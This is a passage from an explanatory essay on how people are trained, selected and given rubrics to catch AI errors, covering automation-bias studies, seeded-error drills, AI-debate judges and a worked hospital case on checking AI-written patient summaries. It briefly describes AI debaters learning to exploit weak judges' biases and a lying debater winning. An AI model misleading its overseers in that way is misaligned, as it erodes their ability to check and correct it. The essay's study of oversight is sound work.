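Experiments that train people to catch a machine's mistakes have had mixed results. The simplest approach is to tell people how the system works and where it fails. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some final-year high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. Those students and a control group then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

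Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students ignore more of the right suggestions. A short text is a weak form of teaching, but in the Pakistani trial, errors in ChatGPT's advice also misled doctors who had 20 hours of AI training.

Warnings can work better when they describe the mistake people tend to make. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues trained people for a simulated flight task and told some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those people followed fewer false instructions from the automated system, but they were no better at noticing events it did not report. If this holds for language models, a lesson on automation bias should help overseers catch false statements but do little to help them notice omissions.

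Another option is to let people experience failures during training. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis, and others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant information before they accepted later diagnoses. Checking more is better than just trusting the aid less, because it can expose wrong advice without making people reject correct advice.

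These experiments tested people soon after training and with a single system, so they provide little evidence about how long the effects last or whether they transfer to a new model. A forecasting tournament provides better evidence about duration. Welton Chang and colleagues found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made people's forecasts of world events 6 to 11% more accurate over a year, and the benefit recurred in each of four years. That training taught general habits, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, which are likely to stay useful longer than lessons about one model's failures.

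Seeded errors could keep overseers in practice after the course ends. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed them. An organisation could put known errors into a model's output in the same way, provided it removes them before anyone relies on the result. Overseers would then see errors more often, and the organisation could measure their hit rate continuously.

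Measuring performance takes more cases than one might expect. To estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*²

cases. An overseer with a hit rate of about 70% would have to face 81 seeded errors for an estimate within 10 points. For a false alarm rate of about 5%, an estimate within 2 points requires 456 outputs that are known to be sound. The second number is the harder one to reach, because someone has to verify every one of those outputs, and an organisation that counts only caught errors will reward overseers for being suspicious.

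### Finding good judges

Selection may achieve as much as training. Only the best fifth of Chen's students performed nearly as well as the radiologists, and an employer who could identify such people early would avoid a lot of teaching. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised the same question about people who judge debates between AI systems. They thought debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability. With weaker judges, debaters would learn to exploit the judges' biases, and training the models would make them more misleading.

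Irving and Askell drew hope from "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Practice and teamwork improved them further. Irving and Askell suggested looking for "superjudges", and said researchers would have to learn whether tests can identify good judges, whether training improves them, and whether their ability carries over from one subject to another. They considered the last question essential, because people will most need such judges where nobody can check the verdict.

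They also described one of their own informal debates, about theoretical computer science, in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the debater who was lying. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding and so could not correct it. In the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore come from the debate format, which is easier to change than the judge.

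Later experiments suggest that people do differ. The ten people who answered Recchia and colleagues' 48 questions without a model averaged 73%. If all ten had the same ability, chance would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 48) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points. The best score, 90%, was more than two and a half standard deviations above the average, and the worst, 50%, was more than three and a half below it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for both. But the best searchers may simply have known more about those subjects, and nobody tested them again on different ones.

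In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues tested selection and training together, by asking people to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones. Some participants were "super-recognisers", people who score exceptionally well on face recognition tests. The training took about five minutes and pointed out common flaws in AI-generated faces, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth.

| Participants | Fakes identified without training | Fakes identified with training |
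|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face recognition | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% |

Selection and training each helped, and the group with both did best. However, the selection test measured a skill close to the task itself, and all the fakes came from one image generator. A newer generator may not produce the flaws that the course taught people to spot.

No test of how well people judge arguments has a comparable record. Irving and Askell distinguished knowing a subject from judging arguments about it well, and suggested that skill at judging might transfer between subjects where knowledge does not. Debate experiments since then have mostly reported averages over many judges who each saw one or a few cases, and we cannot tell from these averages whether the same people keep doing well. Until researchers follow individual judges across subjects, an organisation would be wise to test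 candidates on the material they will oversee.

### Rubrics in place of training

Experts can also write down what a good answer looks like and let others apply the standard. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations, and a model applies them. A criterion might require the answer to tell a patient with certain symptoms to call an ambulance. Someone with no medical training can often check for that, so the criteria let people catch many omissions they would never have noticed on their own.

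But the doctors wrote criteria for particular conversations, so an overseer who faces a new question has only general ones, such as "mentions relevant risks". The overseer needs to know the field to tell which risks are relevant.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team made and used such general criteria. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers had no expertise in teaching methods, but the university's teaching centre employed consultants who did.

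The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts made the wording more descriptive and pointed out where an AI judge's scores differed from their own. They could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their edits were minor. Some also found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot. One developer guessed that expert help would raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured whether it did.

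The experts were then supposed to rate the chatbot's answers. Each rating required reading a whole conversation and writing a justification, which was so tedious that the developers took over. They reasoned that after working with the experts they had a fair idea of how the experts would apply the criteria. In effect, they were claiming some interactional expertise after a few weeks, far less contact than Collins and Evans have in mind. Szymanski and colleagues report no test of whether the developers' ratings matched the experts'.

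An AI judge did the rest of the grading. The developers adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, but its scores could change when they altered the wording. They also treated a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer got full marks on it. This is reasonable for comparing two models but could be dangerous for oversight, because nearly every answer would also get full marks on a criterion that checks for a rare but serious error, such as recommending a drug to someone who is allergic to it.

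The written material also left out part of the experts' skill. Consultants who typed replies to a simulated lecturer said short answers did not convey their deeper reasoning. They also said lecturers sometimes come to them in distress and need to trust them with confidential problems. A criterion can require a sympathetic tone, but someone relying only on the criterion may not recognise when a question about marking comes from a lecturer's fear of losing their job.

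Rubrics therefore work best alongside training. A rubric lists what an overseer should look for, and practice with corrected examples can teach the overseer how strictly to apply it. The gymnastics students who ranked vaults well but marked them a point too low probably needed that kind of practice.

### Checking summaries of patient records

Suppose a hospital uses AI to condense each patient's record, perhaps 60 pages long, into a one-page summary for the family doctor. The hospital can't spare clinicians to check every summary. It could train clerks for a few weeks to compare summaries with records, or use medical secretaries who have talked with doctors for years. The table shows a plausible way to divide the work.

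| Error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | An allergy that appears nowhere in the record | Short course |
| Copying error | A dose of 5 mg where the record has 0.5 mg | Short course |
| Wrong person | The mother's cancer listed as the patient's | Short course |
| Outdated fact | A drug listed as current although doctors stopped it on the third day | Short course, if the record shows the change clearly |
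| Expected item missing | No mention of a test result that is still to come | Short course and a checklist |
| Too much trust in a weak entry | "Heart failure", which one doctor wrote with a question mark and others copied | Immersion |
| Poor emphasis | A mild rash first and failing kidneys last | Immersion for familiar cases, otherwise a practitioner |
| Unexpected item missing | No mention that the patient became confused after starting a new drug | Practitioner |
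| Faulty clinical reasoning | Anaemia blamed on kidney disease when the blood tests suggest bleeding | Practitioner |

Most of the errors that people can learn to catch in a short course are ones they can check by finding the right page of the record. The course could teach where each kind of information is kept, which abbreviations are easily confused and how doctors write that something is absent. Trainees could then practise on a few hundred summaries and get immediate corrections. Some summaries would contain seeded errors, and enough would be sound to keep false alarms down.

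The copied diagnosis of heart failure is different because the record appears to support it. A medical secretary may know that doctors often copy old entries without checking them, and that a question mark early in the record means nobody had confirmed the diagnosis. This is like knowing which papers physicists ignore, but it applies to a single hospital. The secretary could question the entry but would need a doctor to say whether the patient has heart failure.

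The hospital could borrow the division of roles from cervical screening, and let trained clerks approve summaries or refer them to a clinician. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain one serious error each, and that a short course covers 70 of these errors. If the clerks find 90% of those 70 and none of the others, and wrongly refer 5% of the 900 sound summaries, they send

63 + 45 = 108

summaries to clinicians, who are spared the other 892. But 37 of those 892 contain a serious error, and no later test will find it as a repeat HPV test might.

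Clinicians could read a random 100 of the approved summaries, which would contain about four of the 37 errors. That would alert the hospital to the problem but leave most of the errors in place. Clinicians could catch more by also reading the summaries most likely to contain errors. If half of the 37 errors were in the summaries of 150 patients with kidney disease or a recent change of drugs, reading those summaries as well could remove up to 18 more errors. Clinicians would then read 258 summaries in all, about a quarter of the total.
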